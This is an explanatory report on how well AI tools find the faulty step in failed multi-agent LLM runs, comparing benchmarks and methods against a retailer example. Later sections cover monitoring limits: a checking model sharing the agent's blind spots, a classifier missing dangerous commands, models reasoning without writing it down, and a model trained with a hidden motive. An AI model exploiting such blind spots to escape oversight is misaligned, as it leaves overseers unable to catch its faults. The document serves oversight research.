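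Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores from simply asking a model were 52% on short runs (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 39% on longer runs (Claude Opus 4.8). The percentages for longer runs imply that only 28 were tested, so Claude Opus 4.8's true rate on them could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

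*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 harder cases, averaging 156 steps. In half of them, the run continued for at least 48 steps after the faulty one. Its method, RCTA, found the exact faulty step in 24% of these runs. On a sample of 200, it reached 32% with a stronger model, Kimi K3. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) used a different method and also reached 24% on the long runs, and 47% on Who&When as a whole.

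| Failed runs | Model asked directly, 2025 | Model asked directly, 2026 | Specialised method, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs | 31% | 52% | 55% |
| Who&When, longer runs | – | 39% | 33% |
| LongRCA | – | 17% | 24% to 32% |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because the tests used different models and sometimes different samples. In the last row, the 17% and the 32% come from the sample of 200. Luo and colleagues also supplied the correct answer to the agents' task in the Who&When tests, but not in the LongRCA tests. The retailer's manager wouldn't have that answer either, since nobody knew in advance how many customers had stopped buying.

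An exact match is a strict test. RCTA came within five steps of the correct step in 37% of the long runs, which would often be close enough to help a person searching the trace. Two people labelling the same LongRCA run chose the same step only 40% of the time before experts settled their disagreements, so some of RCTA's misses may be defensible. Naming the right agent is easier. RCTA scored 51% on this, but always blaming the role most often at fault in each kind of task would have scored 40%.

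AI already does very well at diagnosing failures in some simpler traces. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs in a collection called Who&When Pro because attribution (identifying what caused a failure) is "nearly saturated" on them. According to *ReCast* (2026), the collection's builders made each of its 12,326 failed runs by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed, so they knew the cause for certain.

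But inserted errors can leave clues. An inserted sentence might, for example, read differently from the surrounding text, and a model could then find the error without understanding the task. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found cues of this general kind in Who&When Pro. High scores on such collections may therefore be weak evidence that a model can diagnose ordinary failures. The paper's remedy is to test models on the runs where the cue alone would lead them to blame the wrong step.

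The scores may also be out of date. None of these tests used the newest models of late 2026, such as Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, and the score on short runs had risen by about 20 percentage points in a year.

### How the best methods search a trace

CoLFA starts from the final result and works backwards, following links between steps. Two steps are linked if one agent hands work to another, or if the same distinctive number, name or phrase appears in both. CoLFA ignores terms that occur in more than about a quarter of the records, because they are too common to connect one step to any other in particular.

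In the retailer's August run, CoLFA would start with the third agent, which sent the emails. The number 9,000 appears in both that agent's work and the second agent's count, so CoLFA would link the two. If the second agent's work names the older order table, CoLFA would also link it to step 4, where the first agent found two tables and read one. CoLFA would then give a language model the details of the linked steps and a brief outline of the others, and ask it which step caused the failure.

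The model would still have to identify the unread table as important. CoLFA helps by leaving out most of the irrelevant detail. When Luo and colleagues instead gave the model the full text of every step, its accuracy on Who&When fell from 47% to 39%. Operators in an alarm flood also have too much information to sort through, but unlike a language model, they are short of time.

RCTA divides a long trace into segments, summarises each one and picks out suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of those steps and compares each one with the instruction that came before it. If the instruction already contained the error, the fault lies with whoever gave the instruction. Otherwise, the agent introduced the error.

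One of the LongRCA runs shows why the origin of a failure is hard to find. An agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as if they covered two nights. Later checks corrected a separate mistake in the budget for food and activities, but not the hotel total. Someone reading backwards from the final plan would pass several steps that appeared to check the budget before reaching the original pricing error.

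Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that RCTA sometimes retrieved evidence that included the faulty step but still identified a different step as the cause, so better retrieval alone won't solve this problem.

### Is checking easier than diagnosing?

An unreliable diagnosis can still save time if the overseer can check it quickly. Suppose a machine is right with probability p, checking its answer takes C minutes, and finding the fault unaided takes D minutes. An overseer who checks first, and searches only if the machine was wrong, needs on average

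C + (1 − p) × D minutes.

Checking a machine's diagnosis first saves time if the check takes less than the machine's accuracy multiplied by the time needed to diagnose the failure unaided. The experts who labelled Who&When needed about 27 minutes a run. If the machine is right 47% of the time, the check must therefore take less than about 13 minutes. At 24%, the limit is about six and a half minutes, though it would be higher for a long trace, which would also take longer to search unaided.

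The calculation assumes that the overseer always recognises a wrong diagnosis. Suppose instead that they accept 90% of correct diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones. With the machine that is right 47% of the time, the share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong is

(0.53 × 0.5) / (0.47 × 0.9 + 0.53 × 0.5) ≈ 39%.

If they accepted only 10% of the wrong ones, the share would fall to 11%. So the machine's benefit depends heavily on the person checking it. An acceptance rate of 50% may not be pessimistic. The testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts let through 86% of the dangerous commands, though approving a command is a different task.

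Some diagnoses are easy to check. If a machine reports that the first agent ignored a table of app orders, the manager can open that table and look for the customers who had supposedly stopped buying. To do this, the manager needs access to the data and enough knowledge of the business to remember that the app exists.

A plausible wrong diagnosis is harder to catch. Suppose the machine attributes the failure to step 17, where the third agent cut the discount to 5%. The manager opens the trace and finds the cut there. Every fact in the diagnosis is correct, but it doesn't explain why the number of lapsed customers had tripled. To see the problem, the manager has to ask what else the diagnosis should explain and know that the normal number is 3,000. Rasmussen called this method testing, and his technicians avoided it when they could.

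Checking a diagnosis takes less searching than making one, because the checker can usually skip most of the trace. But it doesn't always take less knowledge. The checker still needs to know what normal results look like and to notice when a diagnosis leaves something unexplained.

Replaying the run can replace some of this knowledge. If the manager corrects the blamed step and the rerun succeeds, that is better evidence for the diagnosis than a persuasive explanation, though one success could be luck. CoLFA's and RCTA's developers measured agreement with human labels but did not check whether the diagnoses led to successful repairs.

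All these benchmarks also start with a run already known to have failed, so they don't test whether a program can notice a failure. Because the program is asked to name a faulty step, it might well name one in a healthy run too. A manager who leaves every diagnosis to a machine may also lose the practice that would help them check the machine's diagnoses.

### When both models make the same mistake

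A diagnosing model may share much of its training text with the agent it examines, or even be the same model. The retailer's second agent attributed the 9,000 lapsed customers to a slow summer. Another copy of that model, given the trace, might accept the same explanation.

Shared mistakes can greatly weaken a second check. Suppose a diagnosing model misses 20% of faults when its mistakes have nothing to do with the agent's. Now suppose half of the agent's faults come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and that the diagnosing model misses all of these. It then misses

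0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%

of all faults. A second diagnosing model with the same misunderstanding would hardly help. Even if its other mistakes were independent of the first one's, the pair would still miss 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2² = 52%.

People and machines can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's study, the automatic classifier missed 116 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of these, whereas about 16 would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's. Some commands were presumably hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

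Models' blind spots can also affect the benchmarks. The people who labelled the LongRCA runs used summaries from a DeepSeek model to navigate the traces. The summaries did not suggest a cause, and the labellers had to base their labels on the original text. Still, they would have had more trouble finding anything the summaries left out, and the main tests then used a closely related model.

Some evidence suggests that using a variety of methods helps. On the sample of 200 long runs, RCTA found some faulty steps that all five older methods missed, and missed some that they found. The methods ran on the same underlying models, so searching in a different way can be enough to find different faults.

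Checking different evidence should help more than having another reader check the same trace. Any model that compared the retailer's sales accounts with the data would have found the missing app orders, because the figures in the accounts did not come from any of the agents. However, someone still has to think of making the comparison.

### Reading a model's internal activity

A language model's activations are another source of evidence. These are long lists of numbers that the model produces as it reads or writes, and they carry information that may never appear in its answer. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple formula, called a probe, to pick out the faulty step from the activations of small models reading a trace. On the short runs in Who&When, Qwen 7B named the faulty step at most 14% of the time when asked, but a probe of its activations found it 48% of the time.

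Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models contain information about the failure that doesn't reach their answers. They recovered part of it by adjusting the model as it answered, which raised Qwen 7B's score to 30%. But a probe is trained on traces with the faulty step already marked, so it may partly be detecting the kind of surface clues that can make benchmark scores misleading.

Developers also want to know why an agent did something, which they can't learn from a step number alone. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes Anthropic's growing need to find the root causes of its models' misbehaviour. He also reports growing concern that reading a model's written reasoning will catch fewer problems as the model does more of its thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written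 reasoning.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, these descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible.

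In a harder test, researchers trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had AI agents try to work out the motive. The tool helped a lot, but the agents still failed most of the time. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with it and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

The descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes invent details, such as a phrase that was never in the conversation. A reader can catch that kind of error by checking the conversation, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce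 Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* for the cases they reported from pre-release checks on Opus 4.6.

The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens about each activation. That makes it impractical to run over a whole long trace, but an investigator could use it on a few suspicious steps. At the retailer, it might show whether the second agent had considered the app before settling on a slow summer. Companies that use a model over the internet don't normally have access to its activations, so the manager would probably have to ask the supplier to investigate.
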